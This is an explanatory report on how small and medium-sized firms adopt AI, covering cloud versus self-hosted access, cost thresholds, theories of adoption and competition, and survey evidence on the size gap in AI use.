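# Small and Medium-Sized Firms and AI: The Adoption Gap, the Choice Between Cloud and Self-Hosted Models, and the Effect on Competitiveness

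## What counts as a small firm, and the ways it can get AI

Most official statistics define small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as firms with fewer than 250 employees. According to the European Commission's *SME definition*, they make up 99% of all businesses. *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs* (Stratton, Whelan and colleagues, 2025), an Ipsos study for the British government, reports that they provide 60% of private-sector jobs and 52% of private-sector turnover in the UK. SMEs have been slower than large firms to adopt artificial intelligence, including the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. A small firm that wants AI can rent it from a company that runs it or run a model on its own hardware, but it usually has little money for either. Governments worry mostly about whether small firms that wait will lose ground to competitors that adopted AI sooner.

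### Size classes

The EU defines micro firms as those with fewer than 10 staff, small firms as those with fewer than 50 and medium-sized firms as those with fewer than 250. A firm must also stay under a ceiling for either turnover or balance-sheet total. For a medium-sized firm, the ceilings are €50 million in turnover and €43 million in balance-sheet total. These rules decide who qualifies for EU support, and a firm that belongs to a group may have to include the group's figures. Surveys of technology use generally go by headcount alone, so they can count a 40-person subsidiary of a multinational as a small firm even if it uses its parent's IT department.

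In the United States the limit is much higher. The Office of Advocacy, the research arm of the Small Business Administration (SBA), defines a small business as an independent firm with fewer than 500 employees in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Federal programmes instead use 978 separate standards, most of them for a single industry, with limits as high as 1,500 employees or $47 million in annual receipts, according to *What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In August 2026 the SBA proposed cutting the number of standards to 338 and raising the limits, which would let an orange grower with up to 3,500 workers count as small. The proposal was still open for comment when CSIS described it.

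A 300-person engineering company is a small business to American researchers and a large enterprise to European ones. In its tables on business lending, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines small and medium-sized firms as those with fewer than 200 employees in Colombia and fewer than 250 in the Czech Republic. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which the G7 group of large economies drew up after its 2025 summit, compares large firms across its members using a threshold of 100 employees for Canada and 250 for the European countries.

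Data on the smallest firms are also the hardest to find. Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, coordinates the main European survey of business technology, which covers firms with at least 10 employees and self-employed persons combined. Countries may add micro firms, but Eurostat reports that Poland does not. Most European businesses are micro firms, so the survey leaves out most businesses. About 83% of the 1.53 million firms it covers have 10 to 49 staff, and the published shares generally count each firm equally, so the EU's headline rate of AI use is largely the rate for firms of that size. The survey includes accountants but excludes farms, banks and insurers.

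The American survey includes smaller firms than the EU one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of nonfarm businesses of every size that have at least one employee. Most American employers have only a few staff, so the smallest firms weigh heavily in the national figure. Part of the difference between US and EU rates will therefore come from which firms each survey covers.

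British sources cover different sets of firms. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives its headline rate for firms with 10 or more employees and reports micro firms separately. Stratton and colleagues surveyed firms with 1 to 249 employees, leaving out sole traders (people in business on their own). The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) includes sole traders, as well as firms registered for neither sales tax nor payroll tax, which the official business register misses.

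### Models, tokens and memory

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. It takes in a document's tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, which affects how long the user waits, as Trusov, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption*. Providers that charge by volume count both the tokens the customer sends and the tokens the model writes, so a customer who sends a 40-page lease and asks for a one-line answer still pays for all 40 pages.

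A model's parameters, also called weights, are billions of numbers set during training that encode what the model has learned. The companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights private and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models, within the terms of their licences, without any connection to the developer.

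To answer at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many small calculations at once. Developers commonly release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes. A good desktop graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks the model by storing the numbers less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 15 gigabytes, plus some room for the text it is working on, and fits on either card. The rounding reduces quality somewhat, and the loss grows as the numbers get coarser.

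### Five ways to get AI

Trusov and colleagues, who base their advice on interviews and on past successes and failures, treat the decision mainly as a choice between a third party's service and a model on the firm's own premises. That leaves out a good deal of the middle. From least to most control, a small firm has at least these options:

| Way | What the firm pays for | Who sees the data | Who does the upkeep | How good a model |
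|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI features in software it already has, or a seat subscription | The software licence, or a fixed monthly fee per user | The vendor, and often a model provider behind it | The vendor | Often a frontier model; for built-in features, whatever the vendor chose |
| A provider's API | Tokens | The provider | The provider runs the model, the firm maintains its link to it | A frontier model |
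| An open-weight model at a hosting company | Usually tokens | The hosting company | The host runs the model, the firm maintains its link to it | The largest open-weight models |
| A rented GPU | Hours of machine time | The firm, on a machine in someone else's data centre | The data centre keeps the hardware running, the firm does the rest | Any open-weight model that fits the memory it rents |
| A server on the premises | The machine, then electricity, repairs and staff time | The firm | The firm | An open-weight model that fits the machine, usually quantized |

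An accountancy practice with 20 staff might keep the books for local companies, file tax returns and run payroll for some of its clients. It would then hold the salaries and bank details of those clients' employees, who have never dealt with it directly.

The easiest way for the practice to get AI is to buy a monthly assistant subscription for each person who wants one, and to use the suggestions its accounting package already makes about where to book a payment. Stratton and colleagues found that finance software was the most common kind of digital technology among UK SMEs, so a firm like this can get AI features in an ordinary update without deciding to buy them. Free versions of the assistants are another easy option, but they need some care because their terms may let the provider train on what users type.

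An API, or application programming interface, lets a firm's own software send requests to a provider's model. The practice could send every supplier invoice through it and get back the date, amount and tax in the format its ledger uses, but someone would have to write that link and fix it when the provider retires a model. The practice's software could also look up a client's accounts from last year and put the relevant lines into the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Trusov and colleagues say that third-party models limit a firm to adjusting its prompts, the instructions it sends, which seems too strong for an API.

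The practice could also use an open-weight model run by a hosting company. This would work in much the same way, except that the practice could choose a host in its own country and later switch hosts without changing the model. The clients' data would go to the host and never to the model's developer, so the practice would still have to trust an outside company's contract and security.

A rented GPU is a machine billed by the hour, with no AI model installed. The practice would need a contractor to install the model and keep the software secure, but it could choose to run the machine only in the weeks before the tax deadline. It would pay for every hour the machine was on, whether or not anyone sent a request, so the cost per request would depend heavily on utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the firm uses. With 20 people who go home at six, the machine would be idle for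 most of the day.

A server in the office would keep every client file in the building, but one of the 20 staff, or a contractor, would be responsible for updates, backups and breakdowns. The smallest setup may be a laptop running a compact model. Renting a GPU and owning a server both count as self-hosting, because the firm alone controls what runs on the machine; the other arrangements are cloud AI services. Trusov and colleagues credit on-premises systems with better privacy, and fewer outsiders do handle the data. The data is not necessarily safer, though, because a large provider employs a security team, while an accountancy practice usually relies on whichever employee knows the most about computers.

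### Adoption and depth of use

Most official surveys of AI start by asking firms whether they use it. The adoption rate is the share of firms that say yes, and the adoption gap is the rate for large firms minus the rate for SMEs, in percentage points. The G7 blueprint gives the gap as a ratio instead, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If, hypothetically, adoption rose from 20% to 60% among large firms and from 5% to 30% among SMEs, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, while the gap in percentage points would double from 15 to 30.

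Firms that answer yes when asked whether they use AI can differ widely in how much they use it. An accountancy practice where one partner asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as an adopter, and so does a rival where AI drafts every set of accounts. Depth of use covers how many staff use AI, how often, and in how many parts of the business. ONS counts the number of AI technologies per adopting firm, but acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy because not every technology is relevant to every business. In 2026 it added questions on how extensively firms use AI and what share of their employees use it. Larger firms were much more likely to answer that they were unsure, so comparisons of depth between large and small firms are less reliable than comparisons of adoption.

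Measured AI use also depends on who answers the survey. Staff may use AI on their own accounts without the firm recording it, and ONS finds more use when it asks workers than when it asks businesses. It also notes that surveys of senior executives tend to give higher rates than measures that start from particular workers or business functions.

The G7 blueprint borrows a finer scheme from OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, which classifies firms by the complexity of their AI tools and how widely they apply them. "Novices" try off-the-shelf tools on isolated tasks, and "optimisers" use AI more systematically across their work. "Explorers" test customised applications on a limited scale, and "transformers" build AI into most of their operations. More control over the technology may help a firm adopt more complex tools, but it does not by itself spread their use. The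 practice could own a server that only two people use, or have 20 ordinary subscriptions in use all day. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports that most of the firms in its survey of over 2,000 SMEs use off-the-shelf products. The sample is not representative, so it is a poor guide to how common each type of firm is.

### What competitiveness means

People use "competitiveness" loosely. OECD's *SME digitalisation for competitiveness* (2025) links it to reaching new markets and running operations more efficiently, which explains how a firm might become competitive but not how to tell whether it has. Researchers can instead measure productivity, growth, profit, market share and survival.

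Productivity is output for a given amount of input. Stratton and colleagues cite research that measures it as sales per employee, which is easy to calculate from company accounts but also easy to distort. If an accounting practice hands its payroll work to a subcontractor, its sales per employee rise even though its staff work no more efficiently. Value added per worker avoids that problem by subtracting what the firm buys from others, but it still depends on prices. If AI halves the time a tax return takes and the practice halves its fee, staff can file twice as many returns with no change in sales per employee, so the clients' gain doesn't appear in the statistics.

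Growth can mean sales or headcount, and AI might well make the two diverge. Profit matters most to the owners, though in a small firm it depends partly on how much they pay themselves. Market share comes closest to the everyday sense of competing, because one firm's gain has to be another's loss, but it is hard to calculate for a practice whose market is a single town. Survival, or whether the firm is still trading some years later, is simple to record, but any effect takes years to appear. It can also mislead, since a healthy accountancy practice may vanish from the register when its partners retire or sell up.

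## Theory: why firm size matters and what competition does to late adopters

The simplest explanation for the adoption gap is that part of the cost of AI does not depend on how many people use it. A firm has to choose a tool, connect it to its other software and train its staff, and much of that work is the same for ten users as for five hundred. Economists have also proposed explanations based on knowledge, timing and rivalry. Some of these imply that small firms should gain most from AI, or that they lose little by waiting.

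### The adoption threshold

A firm that wants its money back within a year should adopt if

*users × (yearly saving per user − yearly fee per user) > one-off cost*

Suppose an AI assistant saves each employee of the 20-person accountancy practice an hour a week. At $60 an hour over 46 working weeks, that time is worth $2,760 a year per employee, or $2,460 after a $300 annual subscription. The practice would then need nine users to recover a one-off cost of $20,000 within a year. It should therefore go ahead, whereas a practice with six staff should not. The amounts are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the decision is to firm size.

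If the assistant saves only half an hour a week, the saving halves while the fee stays the same. The net gain falls to $1,080 and the threshold rises to 19 users, so almost everyone in the practice would have to use the tool. An owner can hardly know in advance whether it will save 30 minutes or 60. Over three years, at an hour a week, three users would be enough, but an owner who expects to replace the tool next year can't count on three years of savings.

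Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, build a model of a whole economy around a cost of this kind. The cost represents reorganising work, dealing with data security and training employees. Only firms above a certain level of productivity pay it. The more productive firms are also larger, so large firms adopt first, even though adoption costs them more in the model.

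Cloud services lower the number of users a firm needs to recover the cost of adopting AI, because the developer spreads the largest fixed cost, training the model, over all its customers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates this cost from the recurring costs of running, integrating, maintaining and overseeing the model, which do not shrink as more firms use it. If choosing a subscription and learning to use it costs the practice $2,000, a single user is enough to recover that. Linking the assistant to the ledger through an API might bring the one-off cost back to $20,000.

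Self-hosting raises the threshold. If the server, installation and training cost $40,000 and there is no fee per user, the practice needs 15 users to recover the money in a year. If it also pays a contractor $10,000 a year for upkeep, it needs 19. The 20-person practice is therefore barely above the threshold for a server, though it is far above the one for a subscription.

However, cheaper access does not always favour small firms. Firooz and colleagues cite research that found that when cloud services such as Amazon's made computing cheaper, large firms with plenty of data gained most. In the same research, small firms benefited from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because it made raw data easier to process.

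### Knowledge and complementary investment

The formula takes the saving per user as given, but the saving depends partly on what the firm already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argue that this ability comes largely from related knowledge the firm already has. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. At the accountancy practice, a partner who has written spreadsheet macros will probably see sooner than the others what an API could do with supplier invoices.

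Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can buy much absorptive capacity by hiring a consultant, because a good part of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself. A consultant who knows the models does not know which clients send their receipts late. One enthusiast on the staff is not enough either, since colleagues need some background of their own to use what that person learns. A small firm has fewer people who might have the right background, though they can talk to each other more easily.

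Late adopters risk what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice the developments that should change its mind. By the time it does notice, it has more to learn, so catching up costs more and the firm may reasonably decide not to try.

Lockout may not apply to AI assistants. Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on spending on research and development (R&D), which most small firms do not do. They also say that a firm's earlier efforts make little difference where outside knowledge is easy to absorb. An assistant that takes instructions in plain English may be close to that case, and techniques learned on one model may be useless on its successor. Lockout seems more plausible for a firm that wants to run its own models.

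Even firms that understand a technology may have to spend much more on using it well than on buying it. This complementary investment includes training, data, software links and reorganised work. *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter, 1995) describes an example from electronic data interchange (EDI), which let firms' computers exchange orders and invoices directly. Basic software could cost a few hundred dollars, but connecting it to a firm's other systems could cost more than $10,000. Firms that could not afford the connection planned to print the electronic messages and process them by hand, much as people now copy text in and out of a chatbot.

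Suppose the link to the ledger costs the practice $18,000 on top of its subscriptions and saves each user a second hour a week. The practice would need seven users to recover that cost in a year. A firm of four would sensibly buy only the subscriptions, and a survey would still count it as an adopter. Cheap subscriptions could therefore close much of the gap in adoption but leave a gap in depth of use.

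### Why firms adopt at different times

Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, sorted the theories of how technology spreads into four groups:

- **Rank effects:** firms differ in how much they would gain, often because of their size. As the price falls, they adopt in order of gain. The nine-user threshold is a rank effect.
- **Stock effects:** each new user lowers the industry's costs and prices, so the gain from adopting shrinks as more rivals adopt.
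- **Order effects:** early adopters get something that later ones cannot, such as the best sites or the few skilled workers available.
- **Epidemic effects:** firms learn about the technology from those already using it, much as an infection spreads.

A small firm should adopt quickly if order effects are strong, but if stock effects are strong, it may do better to wait until the cost of adopting falls.

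Karshenas and Stoneman tested all four effects on computer-controlled machine tools in 1,056 British engineering plants, 267 of which had adopted the tools by 1980. Among plants that had not yet adopted, larger ones were more likely to do so at any given time, and the likelihood rose over time in a way that suggested learning. Stock effects would have made plants less likely to adopt as others did so, but Karshenas and Stoneman found the reverse, and they found little sign of order effects. Using a later survey, they also concluded that adoption had not affected which plants closed between 1981 and 1986. Adopting this technology late does not seem to have done plants much harm, but it is only one kind of machine, and plants could take years to decide. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009) reports some evidence of stock and order effects in American banks'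 overdraft programmes, after many studies elsewhere had failed to find them.

The same model shows when a firm should wait. Adopting now has to be profitable, and more profitable than adopting a little later. Suppose a five-person practice plans to use an assistant for three years. The assistant would save it $12,300 a year, so the one-off cost of $20,000 is worth paying. But the owner expects that cost to fall to $8,000 next year, because by then the accounting package will connect to the assistant automatically. Waiting a year saves $12,000 and about $1,000 in interest but loses $12,300 in savings, so the owner should wait. A 20-person practice would lose $49,200 by waiting and should adopt now.

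Small firms therefore gain more from waiting, and an adoption gap can open even if every owner knows that AI is profitable. In the machine-tool data, plants delayed buying when they expected the price to fall further. The argument is stronger for a server than for a subscription, which a firm can cancel after a month with little money lost.

Researchers who study small firms usually work with a looser scheme, the technology–organisation–environment framework. It groups the influences on adoption into the technologies available, the firm's own size and resources, and its surroundings, including competitors and regulators. The framework comes from a 1990 book edited by Tornatzky and Fleischer, who usually get the credit, although TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework* notes that DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer wrote the chapter. Iacovou and colleagues used a similar three-part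 scheme for small firms, with perceived benefits, organisational readiness and external pressure. They divided the pressure into competitors' actions and trading partners' demands.

Their evidence came from seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which was planning to buy through EDI. Among the five that did not yet have it, the three that depended heavily on government business were willing to adopt and the other two were reluctant. Competitors mattered less, since most local rivals had no EDI either. Seven firms are too few to show how common this is, but the study made competitive pressure a variable that others could put into questionnaires. For example, *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) includes the hypothesis that a firm's readiness leads directly to experiments with AI only when competitive pressure is high. The framework is better as a checklist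 than as a theory, because it does not explain why a rival's adoption should make a firm more likely to adopt, when stock effects would make it less likely.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two accountancy practices, A and B, compete for the same clients in one town. Each decides whether to adopt AI. The table gives their yearly profits in tens of thousands of dollars, with A's first.

| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
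|---|---|---|
| **A does not adopt** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A adopts** | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

If B does not adopt, A can cut its fees, win clients and make 13 instead of 10. If B does adopt, A makes 9 by following and 6 by holding out. A gains 3 by adopting either way, and so does B. Both therefore adopt and make 9, which is less than they made before AI, because the savings go to clients as lower fees and the practices still have to pay for the software. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An owner in this position could truthfully say that AI had not raised profits, even though giving it up would cut them from 9 to 6.

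The result depends on the two practices being close substitutes, but many clients stay with an accountant they trust even if another is cheaper. If loyal clients keep the late practice's profit at 9.5 instead of 6, and nothing else changes, that practice earns more by not adopting. One practice then adopts and the other carries on much as before.

It also depends on both practices serving the same market. A bakery loses nothing when a bakery in another country starts using AI to plan its deliveries, but an accountant is less safe because an online firm could take on clients in any town.

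The table also covers only one period, so it leaves out the value of waiting. If adoption costs 4 less after a year, the practice that waits gives up 3 and comes out ahead, provided the clients it lost come back. If they do not, there is an order effect and waiting may be a mistake.

Even the 6 is open to question. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models AI as a way to predict demand, which lets firms adjust their staffing and other inputs. When these inputs are important, adoption by some firms lowers the profits of other firms. Otherwise, it raises them. In the long run, prices generally fall and customers gain, as in the table.

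In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested how firms react to their rivals' AI adoption. In late 2025 they asked 3,316 firms in 12 euro-area countries how many similar firms had invested in AI, then told a random half the true figures. Firms' guesses for their own country were on average 14 percentage points too low. Those told the figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% for the rest. Firms raised the AI share of their planned investment by 0.57 points for each percentage point they raised their estimate of domestic rivals' AI investment. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

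A firm might react in this way because it fears losing customers or because it takes its rivals' spending as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger reaction in less concentrated markets, which supports the first explanation, but they call this evidence only suggestive, and they measured plans rather than purchases. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised plans to use robots but had no significant effect on plans for AI. Menkhoff gave German firms figures on adoption in their industry. Firms already using AI cut their prices, which is consistent with the payoff table. Those not yet using it became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to reconcile with a profit of 6.

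Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe another prisoner's dilemma, in which the damage comes from lost wages. Each firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but all the firms in the industry lose sales when those workers spend less. With ten firms, each bears a tenth of the loss it causes, so they all automate more than is good for them as a group. The problem is worst in markets with many competitors, where small firms tend to be. It also depends on how much of their pay workers spend on the industry's own product, which is little in an industry like accounting, where few workers buy the services their firms sell.

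Late adopters across an industry may lose ground only temporarily. In the model that Firooz and colleagues use, cheaper AI first helps the large firms that already have it, and they gain market share. As AI gets cheaper still, smaller firms adopt it and win back some of that share. The largest firms' share peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put American adoption at about 18%, so they expect that share to fall from here. I would not rely heavily on the 15% figure, which comes from an incomplete draft with several assumed parameters.

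The rise and later fall is the more robust part of the result, since it appears whether adoption spreads because AI improves or because AI becomes easier to adopt.

### Why AI might favour small firms

All of this assumes that a user in a small firm gains about as much as one in a large firm. The opposing argument is that small firms gain more, because generative AI, which writes text and code, supplies the specialist skills they lack most. A company with 2,000 staff already has lawyers, marketers and programmers, while a 20-person practice pays outsiders for that work or goes without. If an assistant can draft an engagement letter or write a small program, the practice can do work in-house that it couldn't do before, and the large company only does its existing work faster. If this doubled the saving to $5,520 per user, the threshold for a $20,000 outlay would fall from nine users to four.

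Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) make this case for new businesses in *AI as "Co-founder"*. They argue that AI does the work of early managers and specialists, so a founder needs fewer partners and less money, and they link the release of ChatGPT to a rise in small-firm registrations in China. However, the rise came in places that already had AI patents, which suggests that founders needed some expertise nearby. Similarly, the practice turned to AI because it had no lawyer, but it needs a lawyer's judgement to notice a bad clause in an AI-drafted contract.

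Large firms may also face higher costs. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), on American banks, adds two terms to the fixed cost of adoption, one that grows with the bank's size and one for its complexity. A big bank has to connect AI to systems it has collected over decades of mergers, and its measured productivity suffers in the meantime. *The Headless Firm* (2026) extends the point to upkeep. Where knowledge changes quickly, a large firm has to keep rewriting its many connected systems, which favours small specialists and could help a small design studio, for example. In slower-changing fields, AI makes a large organisation easier to coordinate, which favours size and could hurt a small payroll bureau.

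### What each theory predicts

Almost all of these theories are consistent with large firms adopting first, so we cannot choose between them using adoption rates alone. The theories differ in what they predict will happen next.

| Theory | What to expect if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | The gap is narrow for subscriptions and wide for linked systems and servers | A wide gap even for tools that need no setting up |
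| Absorptive capacity | Firms with digital skills adopt sooner at any size, and training helps more than money | Subsidies alone bring unskilled firms level |
| Value of waiting | Late adopters reach the same results for less money | Early adopters keep pulling ahead |
| Price competition | Fees fall, and firms without AI lose clients to nearby rivals that have it | Firms without AI keep their profits as close rivals adopt |
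| AI favours small firms | Users in small firms gain more than users in large ones | Equal or larger gains per user in large firms |

Some of these can hold at once. A practice might gain more per user than a large competitor and still be too small to cover the cost of a proper link to its ledger. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that larger listed American companies are more likely than smaller ones to buy ChatGPT's business version, but that the larger buyers use it less per employee. This pattern fits more than one row.

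Rank effects also make company data hard to interpret. If the firms with the most to gain adopt first, they may well have been growing faster already, and a comparison of users and non-users would show a difference even if AI had done nothing. The payoff table illustrates the opposite error. When both practices have adopted and each earns 9, comparing them shows no effect, although either would have dropped to 6 without AI.

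## Surveys of adoption: how far small firms trail large ones

In 2025, 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones (10 to 49 staff) used AI, according to the OECD, which pools national surveys from the member countries that have data. Among firms of all sizes the rate was 20.2%, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. National rates vary from more than 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden to 12.2% in Canada, the figure in the G7 blueprint.

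Most of the European numbers come from the survey that Eurostat coordinates. The EU adoption rate hardly moved between 2021 (7.7%) and 2023 (8.1%), then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 (*The Sofia Globe*, December 2025). Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) still gives the 2025 rate. The OECD suggests that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT may have contributed to the recent rise. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that large firms lead because introducing AI is complex and costs money, and because they enjoy economies of scale. Those are the fixed costs behind the adoption threshold, though a survey of who uses AI can't confirm that they explain the gap.

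In the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey, the AI adoption rate among UK firms with 10 or more staff rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the most frequent survey. It splits about 1.2 million employers into six panels and questions each panel once every 12 weeks for a year, according to a summary published by the National Academies. Results come out every two weeks, so an average of six consecutive results covers every panel once. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, counted about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025 from panels of 200,000, a response rate of about 10%. The national rate of AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures tracked in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

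The table compares AI adoption rates by firm size. The German rates come from *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note on Eurostat's data, and the Irish rates come from the CSO, Ireland's statistical office. Willison (2026) averaged the American surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

| Series | Date | Smaller firms | Firms with 250 or more staff | Gap in points |
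|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2025 | 17.4% (10–49 staff) | 52.0% | 34.6 |
| Germany | 2025 | 23.1% (10–49 staff) | 57.0% | 33.9 |
| Ireland | 2025 | 17.2% (10–49 staff) | 57.7% | 40.5 |
| UK | June 2026 | 28% (0–9 staff) | 49% | 21 |
| US | July to October 2026 | 22.1% (10–19 staff) | 40.7% | 18.6 |

Adoption rates are hard to compare between rows because the surveys use different size classes and ask different questions. The American question, for instance, covers only the past two weeks. The German and Irish figures are easier to compare because both countries take part in the same European survey. Large firms in the two countries have almost the same adoption rate, but small Irish firms are six percentage points behind small German ones, so the gap between small and large firms is wider in Ireland.

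### The smallest American firms

The Census Bureau is unusual in publishing AI adoption rates for firms with fewer than five staff. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs* lists the results the Bureau released in May 2026. Willison's averages run to 4 October.

| Staff | Survey released in May 2026 | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 19.0% | 23.3% |
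| 5–9 | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 21.3% | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 37.3% | 40.7% |

In May the three smallest size classes used AI at nearly the same rate. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use had not changed significantly since December among firms with fewer than 20 staff, while it had risen among larger ones. By October the smallest firms led those with 5 to 19 staff by 2.2 points. Willison's chart leaves out the margin of error, but if the Bureau still gets about 20,000 replies per survey, six surveys would total about 120,000, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to rule out that the lead reflects differences in which firms reply.

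The same pattern appeared earlier, when the Bureau asked a narrower question. In February 2025, 7% of firms with one to four staff used AI, second only to firms with 250 or more, at 11%, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. AI use among the smallest firms also seems to have grown faster since May than they expected. In all, 21.5% of them had expected to be using AI within six months, and their October average was already higher. Every other size class was still below its own forecast.

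The smallest firms do not come last, as they would if adoption depended only on its fixed cost. This may be because many of them are new. Allen cites two studies that found young firms, which are often small, to be active users of AI. A firm with three staff also needs nobody's permission to adopt AI, and the person who fills in the survey probably knows whether the other two use a chatbot. The smallest firms' adoption rate fits the idea that a cheap subscription has almost no threshold for adoption.

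### Is the gap growing?

Small firms more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2025, but the gap between them and large firms still widened. ICSB, an international small-business association, reaches this conclusion in *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), which cites OECD adoption rates for 2023 of 7% for small firms, 13.6% for medium-sized firms and 30.4% for large firms. Capsule, a software company, concluded from American data that the gap was narrowing, because large firms used AI at 1.8 times the rate of small ones in early 2024 and small firms had since been adopting it faster.

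ICSB subtracted the two rates and Capsule divided them, which is enough to produce opposite conclusions from the same figures. The OECD rates for 2024, 11.9% and 40%, fill in the middle year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms using AI | 7.0% | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| Large firms using AI | 30.4% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 23.4 | 28.1 | 34.6 |
| Ratio of large to small | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
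| Odds ratio | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In 2025, 52% of large firms and 17.4% of small firms used AI. The odds of using AI, meaning the number of users for each non-user, were 1.08 for large firms (52/48) and 0.21 for small firms (17.4/82.6). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 5.1.

The simple ratio can make the gap seem to narrow or widen, depending on whether one counts users or non-users. Large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and 3.0 times as likely in 2025, so small firms seem to be catching up. But small firms were 1.3 times as likely as large ones *not* to use AI in 2023 and 1.7 times as likely in 2025, so they seem to be falling behind. The odds ratio has the same size whether one counts users or non-users.

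Measured by the odds ratio, small firms were slightly closer to large ones in 2025 than in 2023. They gained ground in the first year and lost a little of it in the second. The 2023 rate for small firms may be rounded, but if the true figure was 6.5% or 7.5%, the odds ratio for that year would be 6.3 or 5.4, still above the 2025 figure. The safest reading is that small firms have kept pace with large ones but have not caught up much. Medium-sized firms, whose adoption rate was 29.5% in 2025, look similar. Their gap with large firms grew from 17 to 22.5 percentage points, while the odds ratio fell from 2.8 to 2.6.

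A gap in points will widen and then narrow even if small firms do exactly what large firms did, only later. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The standard formula for such a curve is

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (t − m)*

where *p* is the share of firms using the technology, *t* is the date, *m* is the date at which half of them use it, and *k* sets the speed. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and it rises in a straight line. If small firms follow the same curve *d* years later, the two lines stay *k × d* apart for good. The odds ratio then never changes, whatever happens to the gap in points. With an odds ratio of 5, the rates run like this:

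| Large firms | Small firms | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 8% | 22 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 17% | 33 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 32% | 38 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64% | 26 | 1.4 |
| 98% | 91% | 7 | 1.1 |

The second and third rows are close to the OECD's figures for 2023 and 2025. On this curve the gap peaks at 38 percentage points, when about 69% of large firms and 31% of small ones use AI. If large firms kept up their pace of 2023 to 2025, they would reach 69% around 2027. At that pace, small firms are three to four years behind.

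Those dates are too uncertain to plan around. EU adoption has not followed a smooth curve. It barely grew between 2021 and 2023, so a delay calculated from two fast years may not hold in slower ones. The formula also assumes that nearly every small firm will adopt eventually. If adoption levelled off at 60% among small firms and 98% among large ones, the 38-point gap would be permanent. Three years of data are too few to distinguish a delay from a lower ceiling, because the two curves look much the same at the start.

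### Size or sector

Part of the gap could come from the industries large firms work in rather than their size. In 2025, 57.3% of information and communication firms across the OECD used AI, compared with 36.8% in professional and scientific services. In the UK, the ONS found that 58% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 13% of construction firms.

Suppose 60% of software firms and 10% of construction firms use AI, whatever their size. If software firms make up half of large firms but only a tenth of small ones, and the rest are construction firms, then 35% of large firms and 15% of small ones use AI. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in industry mix.

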